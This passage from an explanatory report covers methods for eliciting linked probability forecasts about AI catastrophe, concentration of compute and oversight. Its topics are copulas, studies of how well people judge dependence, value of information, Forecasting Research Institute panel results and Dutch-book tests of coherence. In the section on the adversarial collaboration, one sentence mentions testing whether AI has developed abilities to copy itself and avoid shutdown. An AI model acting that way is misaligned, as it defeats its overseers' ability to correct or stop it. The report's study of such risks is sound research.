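where F(s) and G(l) are the percentiles of s and l. A theorem that Abe Sklar proved in 1959 guarantees that every joint distribution has this form, so separating the two tasks loses nothing. Independence is the special case in which K simply multiplies the percentiles.

The usual choice is the Gaussian copula. It converts each percentile into the matching point on a standard normal distribution, treats the two points as a pair from a joint normal distribution with correlation r, and converts them back to percentiles. Ana has to supply only r for two quantities, but for twenty she would have to supply 190 correlations, one for each pair.

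She can get r from a concordance probability, which is the chance that two draws differ in the same direction on both quantities. Clemen and Reilly's example is to pick two men at random and ask, given that the first weighs less than the second, how likely he is to be shorter too. For Ana the question would be: "Imagine two separate futures. Given that the five largest owners hold a larger share of compute in future A than in future B, what is the probability that AI also causes larger losses in A?" Suppose she answers 0.6, where 0.5 would mean no relationship. The conversion has two steps:

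τ = 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2

r = sin(πτ/2) = sin(0.1π) ≈ 0.31.

The symbol τ stands for Kendall's tau, a correlation based only on the order of the values.

Clemen and Reilly warn that the question becomes awkward when there is no population to draw from, as there is with men but not with the year 2030. A Gaussian copula allows a simpler check. The difference between two independent draws from a joint normal distribution is also joint normal and has the same correlation, so Ana's 0.6 must equal her probability that losses will be above her median for them if the compute share is above her median for it. If she answers 0.75 to that question, either one of her answers is wrong or the Gaussian copula does not suit her beliefs. Werner and colleagues think questions about medians should be used more often.

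The Gaussian copula's main weakness is in the extremes. The table shows the chance that losses are in the top few percent of Ana's distribution for losses, given that the compute share is in the same top percentage of her distribution for compute share.

| Top part of each distribution | Independent | Gaussian copula, r = 0.31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 60 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 22 percent |
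| 1 percent | 1 percent | 6 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent | 1.6 percent |

As the compute share becomes more extreme, the chance that losses are equally extreme keeps falling towards zero, as it would for any correlation below 1. On the bell curve, a compute share z standard deviations above average raises the expected loss by only 0.31z standard deviations. Losses then have to exceed their expected value by another 0.69z to be equally extreme, and that gap grows with z while the spread of the losses stays the same.

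A Student t copula behaves differently because a shared random factor occasionally makes both quantities extreme at once. With three degrees of freedom and the same r, it gives the same 0.6 for both of Ana's answers, so those answers cannot distinguish it from the Gaussian copula. But the chance in the right-hand column would level off at about 22 percent. If she believes that one shock, such as a failure at a company that runs much of the world's AI, could produce the most extreme outcomes together, the Gaussian copula will understate the chance of the combination she cares about. Werner and colleagues criticize the financial industry for relying on the Gaussian copula before the 2008 crash without justifying the choice.

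The interviewer therefore has to ask about extremes separately. Werner and colleagues describe how Arbenz and Canestraro asked actuaries to list the possible causes of an extreme loss in one line of business. For each cause, the actuaries estimated how likely it was to be present if such a loss occurred, and how likely it was to produce an extreme loss in a second line. Multiplying the two estimates for each cause and adding the results gives the chance of an extreme loss in the second line if there is one in the first. The actuaries reportedly found this easy, but someone who lists overlapping causes will count some of the risk twice.

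*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) proposes choosing the copula according to what the expert knows. It suggests a Gaussian copula if the expert knows pairwise correlations, and a t copula or a similar one if the expert has beliefs about extremes. Otherwise, it suggests using only the range that the marginals allow. It also describes the elicitation of dependence as underdeveloped, much as Werner and colleagues did nearly a decade earlier.

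### Which questions people answer best

*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) is the standard comparison of methods for eliciting dependence, and it tested six of them in two studies. MBA students with some statistical training judged how closely pairs of quantities were related, such as height and weight or a share price and a stock index, and the researchers compared their answers with data. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) lists the six methods as a rating of the strength of the relationship, a correlation, a conditional quantile (the expected percentile of one quantity given the other), a concordance probability, a joint probability and a conditional probability.

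Asking the students directly for the correlation gave the most accurate answers, without any special trouble with inconsistency, and they found this method the easiest. Werner and colleagues add that the seven-point verbal scale and the concordance question also did fairly well. Conditional probabilities came fourth for accuracy and were among the worst for consistency. Joint probabilities were the least accurate and often implied impossible correlations. This is a problem for AI forecasters, because cells are joint probabilities, and chains and networks consist of conditional ones. Most of the 53 case studies that Werner and colleagues found nevertheless used Bayesian networks, which usually take conditional probabilities as input.

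However, the advantage of asking for a correlation is neither large nor certain. In Clemen and Reilly's earlier pilot, 58 students judged three pairs of financial returns whose true correlations were 0.95, 0.74 and 0.17. The average error was 0.24 for both direct correlations and conditional quantiles, and 0.25 for concordance probabilities. Researchers also disagree about what a 1982 experiment by Gokhale and Press showed. Clemen and Reilly cite it as showing that trained people can judge the correlation in a scatterplot reasonably well, while Werner and colleagues cite it as showing that even statisticians find this hard.

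An error of about 0.25 in a correlation may not matter much in some problems. When Clemen and Reilly shifted the correlations by that amount in a model of an airline's profits, the average profit changed by less than 7 percent in half of the cases. Such an error would matter a great deal for O and X, whose correlation in Ana's table is 0.11. An error of up to 0.25 in either direction puts P(X|O) anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35, so Ana could no longer say whether a restriction should raise or lower her probability of catastrophe.

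The best method for quantities is also hard to apply to yes-or-no events. With P(O) = 0.5 and P(X) = 0.205, the correlation between O and X cannot exceed 0.51, even if catastrophe happens only after a restriction. Someone who thinks of 1 as the strongest possible link and answers 0.7 has given an impossible correlation. Conditional probabilities are still the natural thing to ask for with such events, although they worked poorly with MBA students, and two experiments in Werner and colleagues' review suggest how to improve the answers. Moskowitz and Sarin found that people gave much more consistent conditional probabilities when they could see a table of the joint probabilities. Zagorecki and Druzdzel let participants experiment with three invented causes of "anti-gravity" in an unknown rock and then asked for the probabilities. Answers were most accurate with questions designed for the leaky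 noisy-OR, which take one cause at a time, and least accurate with direct questions about combinations of causes.

More conditions also make a question harder. Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, asked 14 researchers and graduate students how power station emissions related to air pollution in Alabama. The study used both real data and an artificial version with altered relationships. Some questions supposed that emissions from as many as five stations were above their medians. Others asked for one correlation and then for the ratio of each further correlation to it. Errors tended to grow with the number of conditions. The ratio method had an average error of 0.23 on the real data. The average error was 0.43 to 0.49 for the ratio method on the artificial data and for the other method on both datasets.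 People may therefore do well only where the pattern makes physical sense to them, which is not encouraging for a subject as new as AI.

In that experiment, skill at forecasting single quantities did not predict skill at judging how they depend on each other. The person with the best-calibrated estimates of single quantities in one group gave one of the least accurate estimates of how the quantities were related. Choosing panel members by their record on separate questions could therefore select the wrong people for a joint forecast.

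Asking the same person in several ways helps a little. In *A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgement* (2020), people gave their beliefs about five relationships by drawing them on a graph and through a longer procedure. The correlation between the two sets of best guesses was statistically significant for four of the five relationships but never exceeded 0.45, so much of each answer came from the method. Averaging answers from different methods reduces this noise, but adding people reduces the error much more, as Winkler and Clemen found in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (2004). With a fixed amount of interview time, it is better to take several people through one chain, with the full table in front of them, than to question Ana six different ways.

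## Which linked questions are worth asking, and what have panels answered?

Each added question roughly doubles the number of probabilities a joint forecast needs, so a panel with a few hours can link only a handful of events to catastrophe. It should choose the events whose outcomes would most change its forecast of catastrophe. Value of information measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change a forecast on another.

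### Value of information

McCaslin and colleagues, who carried out their study for the Forecasting Research Institute, base their measure on the logarithmic score. This is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Someone who was certain and right scores 0, and everyone else scores less. Ana gives X a probability of 0.205, so she expects to score

0.205 × ln 0.205 + 0.795 × ln 0.795 = −0.507.

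If she learns the answer to O first, she will forecast either 0.25 or 0.16. The same sum for each case, averaged over the two, gives −0.501. The value of information is the improvement, about 0.006. The appendix to the study reaches the same number through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

VOI = P(O) × D(P(X|O), P(X)) + P(not O) × D(P(X|not O), P(X))

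D(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

For Ana this is 0.5 × 0.0059 + 0.5 × 0.0066 = 0.0063. Knowing for certain whether X would happen would raise her expected score to 0, a gain of 0.507, so O is worth 0.0063 / 0.507, or 1.2 percent of the maximum. McCaslin and colleagues report this percentage because someone who is already nearly certain about X has little left to learn, and every question would look useless for that person if judged by the raw score.

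The measure depends on both how likely the event is and how much it would matter. News of a restriction would move Ben's forecast from 0.169 to 0.25, a larger change than Ana's. But he gives a restriction only a 0.1 chance, so O is worth 0.5 percent of the maximum to him. It is worth about 0.06 percent to Dana, because her forecast would hardly change.

Concentration is slightly more informative for Ana than oversight, at 1.4 percent. Learning both answers would be worth 2.1 percent, less than the sum of their separate values, because the two tend to occur together and the answer to one partly predicts the answer to the other. A panel that ranks questions one at a time can end up with several that carry the same information.

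An important event can have a low value. If restrictions made catastrophe less likely but governments imposed them mainly when danger was high, the two influences could cancel out and give O a value of zero.

### The conditional trees study

In interviews of about an hour each, McCaslin and colleagues questioned 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. They first asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. They then asked for events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would raise that probability a lot, usually at three successive dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each interview produced a conditional tree, a simple Bayesian network whose branches lead through these events to extinction or survival. The interviewers offered $1,000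 to anyone whose interview yielded one of the most valuable questions.

The research team turned the interview answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the team used their responses, along with input from colleagues who stood in for the experts, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. They rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Eleven experts also rated a few questions each. On average, these experts put the risk of extinction at 17 percent, compared with the superforecasters' 0.25 percent.

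| Event | Superforecasters, percent of maximum | Experts, percent of maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the world responds poorly | 6.34 | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel or the internet by 2030 | 3.55 | 1.26 |
| No highly capable AI that also passes tests of safe behavior exists by 2070 | 0.37 | 14.71 |
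| An AI arms race has no clear winner by 2030 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| The US legally limits anyone's computing capacity by 2050 | 0.13 | not asked |

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average about nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the difference between the two sets of questions was not statistically significant. The popular questions are easy to beat on this measure, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because people on forecasting sites pick questions that interest them and seldom consider how the answers would change the estimated risk of extinction. The eight superforecasters had also helped to choose the interview questions that they later rated.

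One person can strongly affect an average of eight. The question about AI shutting people out averaged 3.55 percent of the maximum value, mostly because of one superforecaster. This person gave the event a 0.5 percent chance but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. Half of their total risk therefore came from a 1-in-200 event, which made the question worth 25 percent of the maximum for them. The other seven averaged about 0.5 percent. If this person had answered as the others did, the overall ratio would have dropped from nine to about six. The question on a million deaths also ranked first because of one person's strong opinion.

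After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions in their main surveys. The study is therefore better evidence that interviews can produce informative questions than that those questions are ranked correctly. The gap between 6.34 and 0.13 percent is weak evidence that limits on computing capacity matter little.

The ratings of the 2030 questions also changed when the same people rated them again. The correlation between the one-minute and 20-minute ratings was 0.03, compared with 0.99 for questions about the later dates. Every superforecaster first gave a question about rapidly growing AI revenue a value of zero, but it later ranked second among the 2030 questions. The extra thinking time, or news in the two months between surveys, may explain some of these changes.

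The forecasters' first answers often implied that an event and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone, which is incoherent. The survey software prompted them to revise these answers, and the researchers contacted anyone whose answers were still incoherent. The final answers are coherent because of this correction, so they don't show how coherent forecasters are without help. The researchers also calculated the risk of extinction if an event did *not* happen, instead of asking for it in the main survey, which gave respondents one less chance to contradict themselves.

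### A full joint forecast, and its public version

Ratings of single questions cannot show how the events combine, so McCaslin and colleagues gave seven of the superforecasters a spreadsheet with all 16 combinations of answers to four top questions. Two were the questions about AI shutting people out and about a million deaths, and the others concerned pathogens able to cause extinction and AI systems that seek power. The forecasters gave the probability of each combination and the probability of extinction if it occurred. The probabilities of the combinations had to add up to 100 percent, and the spreadsheet displayed the implied overall risk of extinction. Each person thus supplied a complete joint distribution over the four questions and extinction, much as Ana did over three questions.

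On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.94 percent. Their estimate rose to 6.2 percent if experts judged extinction-level pathogens feasible by 2030 and AI killed a million people by 2050. They gave a 2.8 percent chance that both would happen. The risk would be 10.7 times the average if all four events happened and 0.3 times the average if none did.

The 0.94 percent was surprising because the average had been 0.25 percent in the main survey several months earlier. Five of the seven had not changed their minds, while the other two had moved from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and from 1 to 4.2 percent. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether recent events or working through the combinations had caused the increases.

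In August 2024 McCaslin and colleagues opened a version to the public on Metaculus. It has one question on extinction, four on the most informative earlier events, and four conditional pairs. In a conditional pair, forecasters estimate the probability of extinction if the earlier event happens and if it doesn't. Together with the event's own probability, a pair gives the joint distribution of that event and extinction. The series doesn't link the four earlier events to one another, so it contains less information than the spreadsheet did. The extinction forecasts will also go unscored for decades.

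### Why one question explains so little of a disagreement

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together. McCaslin and colleagues therefore define a question's "value of discrimination" as how much two people's disagreement will shrink, on average, once they know the answer. O is expected to remove all of the disagreement between Ana and Ben, who differ only about how likely a restriction is. The value is negative for Ana and Dana, whose disagreement grows by about 80 percent on average.

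In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Its report is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The 22 participants were 11 "concerned" experts and 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, debated and proposed questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

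The median concerned participant moved from 25 percent to 20, and the median skeptic from 0.10 percent to 0.12. Many participants attributed their changes to something other than the arguments they heard. One of the strongest questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

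The size of the gap helps explain this. If the two groups agreed on the chance of catastrophe with and without some event, as Ana and Ben do for O, all their disagreement would come from how likely they thought the event was. To arrive at 0.12 percent and 20 percent, they would have to differ on that probability by a factor of more than 160.

The two groups had similar expectations for powerful AI. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts of AI catastrophe were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and included large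 falls in population or well-being, with skeptics at 30 percent and concerned participants at 40 percent.

Several questions together might explain more than one alone. But the Forecasting Research Institute did not ask how the questions were correlated, so it could not say how participants would change their forecasts if, for example, METR found power-seeking behavior and AI could also write and deploy new AI systems on its own. Adding up the separate values would overstate the effect if the questions overlap, as C and O do for Ana.

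### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent surveys mostly use one condition, the pace of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at most mental and physical work. O and the threshold for X come from the ninth wave of the institute's expert panel. The institute reported these forecasts for the higher threshold, the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

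| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08 percent | 1 percent | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1 percent | 5 percent | 5 |
| 2100 | 2 percent | 10 percent | 5 |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold. That is true for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is about twelvefold. The 2030 figures are also the hardest to interpret, because the scenario and the catastrophe are forecast over the same years.

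A question about the pace of progress would be unusually informative. Someone who held the two forecasts for 2100 and thought slow and rapid progress equally likely would put the overall risk at 6 percent. Learning which pace occurred would be worth about 7 percent of the maximum, more than the superforecasters' average for any question in the conditional trees study. This calculation ignores the moderate scenario, and a set of medians may not describe any one person's beliefs.

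The same survey asked separately about oversight and smaller disasters. On the question O comes from, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance of a restriction by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a late one thought that such restraint by companies would replace government action.

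The median expert also gave a 62 percent chance of an AI-driven event at X's threshold by 2050, compared with 70 percent for superforecasters and 35 percent for the public. Experts gave a 25 percent chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031, and a 50 percent chance by 2035. Multiplying these medians gives a chance of 0.62 × 0.25, or about 0.16, that the *first* such event falls between those dates. X also counts later events, so Ana's 0.205 is plausible. But the Forecasting Research Institute did not ask how likely such an event would be if a government had restricted a release, although the same panel answered questions about both.

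A month later the panel forecast benefits under the same scenarios. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 after slow progress and 500,000 after rapid progress. American life expectancy in 2100 would be 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress. A planner can therefore compare the gains from rapid progress with its risks. But only the pace of progress links the two sets of forecasts, so the planner cannot use them to estimate how many people would die of malaria in a world that had already suffered an AI catastrophe.

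The scenarios may also leave out slower futures. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that even the slowest scenario assumes faster progress than several earlier forecasts did. Evidence from biology suggests the opposite mistake, underestimating progress. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that biosecurity and biology experts put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models gained certain capabilities. Its *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* adds that the experts did not expect these capabilities before 2030, but that tests indicated some had already arrived. An expert who accepted those tests could use the conditional forecast to raise the estimate without waiting for a new survey.

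### Disagreement about pace and disagreement about consequences

A scenario survey can also show where a disagreement lies if it asks how likely each scenario is as well as what would happen in it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public in this way. Respondents forecast the US economy without assuming a scenario, then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and gave a probability for each scenario. The average economist gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030.

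The median overall forecast for annual growth was 2.5 percent in every group. Under rapid progress, economists expected growth of 3.5 percent by 2050. They also expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62 to 55 percent, and the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of wealth. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in the labor force, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. Economists gave similar overall forecasts but were much less sure what would happen under rapid progress.

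To find out why experts disagreed, the researchers divided the total variance of the forecasts. With G for growth and S for the scenario, the standard formula is

Var(G) = Var(E[G|S]) + E[Var(G|S)].

Var(E[G|S]) measures how far apart the scenarios' average forecasts are, weighted by how likely each scenario is. E[Var(G|S)] is the average spread of forecasts within a scenario, which includes disagreement between forecasters and each forecaster's uncertainty.

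Suppose rapid progress has a 20 percent chance, and that average growth is 3.5 percent with it and 2.25 percent without it. The variance between the scenarios is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.25² = 0.25. If forecasts within each scenario have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the variance within each scenario is 1. Learning which scenario had occurred would remove only a fifth of the total variance.

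Karger and colleagues concluded that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. The experts differ as Ana and Dana do, so rapid progress would not settle the argument and could widen it. This contradicts a common view that economists expect modest effects because they underestimate the technology, so better forecasts of AI capabilities would do less to settle the economic debate than that view suggests.

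Unlike the catastrophe panel, the survey covered policy. Respondents estimated how six proposals would change growth and labor force participation, both in general and under rapid progress, and said which proposals they supported. Among economists, 72 percent favored retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37 percent a universal basic income and 14 percent a job guarantee. A panel could use the same design for oversight and catastrophe, with forecasters estimating both how much a restriction would change the risk of catastrophe and how likely catastrophe would be if a restriction were adopted.

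### The pairs that are still missing

In 2023, Metaculus held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause in AI development. The workshop was an early attempt to connect policy, concentration and risk, and it aimed to find the policies that would most reduce existential risk from AI. About 20 forecasters and specialists considered four versions of the year 2030, which differed in how fast AI advanced, whether one developer or many led the field, and whether labs and countries cooperated. The participants listed developments that would push the world towards each version, matched them with possible policies, and made forecasts.

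One forecast concerned the number of leading developers in 2030, counting any that had trained a model with computing power within a factor of ten of that used for the first transformative AI. Forecasters put the chance of more than ten such developers at 51 percent under one policy towards AI hardware and 68 percent under the other. These figures therefore don't measure the effect of restricting a model's release or the share of compute that a few owners hold. Metaculus called the workshop's forecasts low to moderate in resilience, and an average of only five or six people answered each question.

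None of these panels has asked about any of the three pairs among C, O and X. The nearest questions are these:

| Pair | Nearest question that a panel has answered | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C and O | Hardware policy and the number of leading developers | Counts developers, not owners' shares, and hardware policy is not a restriction on release |
| C and X | An AI arms race with no clear winner, and extinction | Measures investment and company values, with a far worse outcome than X |
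| O and X | US limits on computing capacity, and extinction | Limits hardware, not releases, again with a far worse outcome |

The arms-race question is close to the reverse of C, since it could come true if private investment is very high and no technology company dominates. McCaslin and colleagues found that it left the superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk unchanged and multiplied the experts' by 1.1. This is little evidence that concentration is irrelevant to X, because the question could also come true through spending by the US and Chinese governments, and only four experts answered it.

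There is some evidence on O and X from narrower risks. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that biology experts' forecast of an epidemic fell back almost to 0.3 percent when they assumed that companies had to screen orders for synthetic DNA and that AI models had safeguards. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, several risks still had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe with safeguards. Both surveys asked about measures already in force across an industry, whereas a single restricted release would satisfy O.

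C has received the least attention, because no panel has forecast even its marginal probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the construction of very large data centers and the market value of technology companies, but a forecaster could be right about both without knowing whether five owners will hold 75 percent of the world's compute.

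The pair O and X would be the easiest to complete, because the panel has already forecast O and something close to X. It would need only to match the dates for X and add P(X|O), and P(X|not O) could then be calculated. Asking for both conditional probabilities would be better, because the extra answer could be used to check whether each person's forecasts are consistent.

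## How is a set of linked forecasts tested for coherence?

A set of stated probabilities is coherent if at least one joint distribution fits them all. A forecaster may be unable to fail this test unless some of the answers can be checked against the others. For example, any three numbers from 0 to 1 can be the probabilities of C, O and X. A panel can make the test possible by asking for P(O), P(X), P(X|O) and P(X|not O), because any three of these usually determine the fourth. The answers have to come from one person at one time, since news that arrives between two questions can justify numbers that don't fit together.

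### Checks by hand

Simple arithmetic is enough to apply these rules:

| Rule | Ana's numbers |
| --- | --- |
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.205 + 0.795 = 1 |
| An event is no more likely than another that it guarantees | P(O and X) = 0.125, P(X) = 0.205 |
| An overlap stays within the range its marginals allow | P(C and O) = 0.36, between 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Two marginals add up to the overlap plus the chance of at least one | 0.5 + 0.205 = 0.125 + 0.58 |
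| P(O) times P(X given O) equals P(O and X) | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 |
| P(X) is the weighted average of its two conditional probabilities | 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.205 |

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten rules of this kind into an automated test.

Suppose another forecaster, Eli, agrees with Ana that P(X|O) is 0.25 and P(X|not O) is 0.16, but puts P(X) at 0.30. The weighted average can only range from 0.16, if he is certain there will be no restriction, to 0.25, if he is certain there will be one, so no value of P(O) can raise it to 0.30.

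A P(X) of 0.22 fits the two conditional probabilities if P(O) is (0.22 − 0.16) / (0.25 − 0.16), or two-thirds. To find a contradiction, the organizer would also have to ask for P(O) and get a different answer.

### Turning a contradiction into a sure loss

A bet on an event at price p costs p and pays 1 if the event happens. Someone who gives the event a probability of p expects to break even whether they buy or sell the bet at that price. Suppose, then, that Eli will buy or sell bets at his stated probabilities. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that loses him money whatever happens.

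Ana can make one from Eli's three answers. She sells him a bet on X at 0.30. She also buys two called-off bets on X from him, one at 0.25 that he refunds unless O occurs, and one at 0.16 that he refunds if O occurs. The table shows her gains.

| Outcome | Bet on X, sold at 0.30 | Bet on X if O, bought at 0.25 | Bet on X if not O, bought at 0.16 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O and X | −0.70 | +0.75 | refunded | +0.05 |
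| O without X | +0.30 | −0.25 | refunded | +0.05 |
| X without O | −0.70 | refunded | +0.84 | +0.14 |
| neither | +0.30 | refunded | −0.16 | +0.14 |

Whether or not O occurs, one of the called-off bets stands, and it pays Ana 1 whenever she owes Eli 1. She keeps the difference between the prices, which is 0.05 if O occurs and 0.14 if not. If Eli also trades bets on O at 0.5, she can buy 0.09 of a bet on O and gain 0.095 either way. This is the difference between Eli's 0.30 and the 0.205 that his other answers imply.

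Similar reasoning shows why the fair price of a called-off bet is a conditional probability. Ana can copy a called-off bet on X at price q by buying a bet on "O and X" and selling q units of a bet on O. If O fails, nobody owes anything. If O occurs, she owes q and receives 1 if X also occurs. The copy costs P(O and X) − q × P(O) to set up, which is zero only if q = P(O and X) / P(O), the probability of X given O.

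If someone states P(O) = 0.5, P(O and X) = 0.125 and P(X|O) = 0.30, the copy of the called-off bet costs 0.125 − 0.15 = −0.025, so Ana receives 0.025 for taking it. She then sells them the called-off bet at 0.30. The two positions cancel in every outcome, and she keeps the 0.025.

### De Finetti's theorem

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti published the general result in 1937, in an essay translated into English as *Foresight* (1992). For any finite set of events, a Dutch book against someone's stated probabilities exists if and only if no joint distribution fits them.

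One half of the proof assumes that a joint distribution fits the stated probabilities. Under that distribution, every bet at those prices has an average gain of zero, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that made money in every row would have an average gain above zero, so no such combination exists.

The other half uses geometry. Each possible outcome is a point with one coordinate per event, equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For the two events "X" and "not X", the possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A joint distribution gives each outcome a weight, so the coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these points. In this example, they form the straight line between the two points.

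Someone who gives 0.5 to X and 0.6 to its opposite is at the point (0.5, 0.6), above that line. When a point lies outside the set of weighted averages, a flat boundary can always separate the two. The direction from the point towards the boundary gives an opponent the winning stakes. The opponent buys bets on the events whose numbers rise in that direction and sells bets on those whose numbers fall. Every possible outcome is on the far side of the boundary, so the bets make money whichever outcome occurs. Here both numbers fall, so the opponent sells both bets for a total of 1.10 and pays out 1.

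Philosophers dispute whether this makes incoherence irrational. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, Eli can refuse to bet, and an opponent who took the other side of Ana's bets would give him a sure gain. Bets that are acceptable individually may also be unacceptable together. For example, someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might take either of two $2 bets but not both. These are good objections to the claim that incoherent people will lose money, but they matter less to a panel organizer, who needs to know that Eli's answers can't all be right.

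Incoherence can also be shown without betting, by using the Brier score. This is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Suppose the forecasts are 0.5 for X and 0.6 for not-X. If X happens, they score a total of 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61. If it doesn't, they score 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. Replacing them with 0.45 and 0.55 lowers the totals to 0.605 and 0.405, an improvement of 0.005 in both cases. According to *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014), de Finetti treated the absence of any alternative that scores better in every case as a second meaning of coherence.

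A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that under any continuous proper scoring rule, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better in every possible outcome. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, later replaced continuity with a weaker condition and proved that this condition cannot be weakened further.

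### Why checking pairs is not enough

Suppose someone gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic a 0.5 chance each of being the developer that uses the most AI compute at the end of 2030. No two of them can both be first, so every overlap is zero. Each pair is coherent on its own, because two events with probabilities of 0.5 need not overlap. But the three probabilities add up to 1.5, and at most one of the events can happen. An opponent who sells this person all three bets at 0.50 each collects 1.50 and pays out no more than 1.

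For three events, the missing rule is

P(C) + P(O) + P(X) − P(C and O) − P(C and X) − P(O and X) ≤ 1.

This follows from counting the events that occur in any row of the joint distribution and subtracting the number of pairs that occur together. The result is 0 if none or all three of the events occur and 1 if one or two do, so its average cannot exceed 1. The average is 0.674 for Ana's numbers and 1.5 for the forecasts for the three developers. Larger sets of questions add rules about four or more events at once, and a checklist soon becomes unmanageable.

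### The general test

Searching for a joint distribution directly is easier. For C, O and X, the unknowns are the eight row probabilities. None can be negative, and they must add up to 1. Each stated probability adds an equation, such as "the four rows in which X happens add up to 0.205". A conditional probability does too, since P(X|O) = 0.25 means P(O and X) − 0.25 × P(O) = 0. These constraints are all linear, so linear programming, a standard method, can either find eight numbers that satisfy them or prove that none exist.

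The organizer has to leave out any row that the questions' wording makes impossible. If one question is whether a restriction comes by 2028 and another is whether it comes by 2030, no row should have a yes to the first and a no to the second.

A yes-or-no verdict is too strict in practice, because people round their answers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit that an opponent can guarantee per unit staked:

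L = max over stakes b of [min over rows j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if that event happens in row j and 0 otherwise. The stake bᵢ is positive if the opponent buys the bet and negative if the opponent sells it. The opponent chooses the stakes, and only the profit in the worst row counts.

The largest profit per unit staked that an opponent can guarantee by betting against the stated probabilities equals their distance from the nearest coherent forecast, where distance is the largest change in any single probability. If a coherent forecast differs from each stated probability by at most d, the opponent's average profit under that forecast's joint distribution is at most d per unit staked, and a guaranteed profit can't exceed the average. The minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, implies that some set of stakes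 guarantees a profit equal to the full distance.

For the three developers, the opponent sells a third of a bet on each. The opponent collects 0.5 and pays out at most a third, so the profit is at least 0.167. The nearest coherent forecast gives each developer a third, which changes each answer by 0.167, the same amount as the guaranteed profit.

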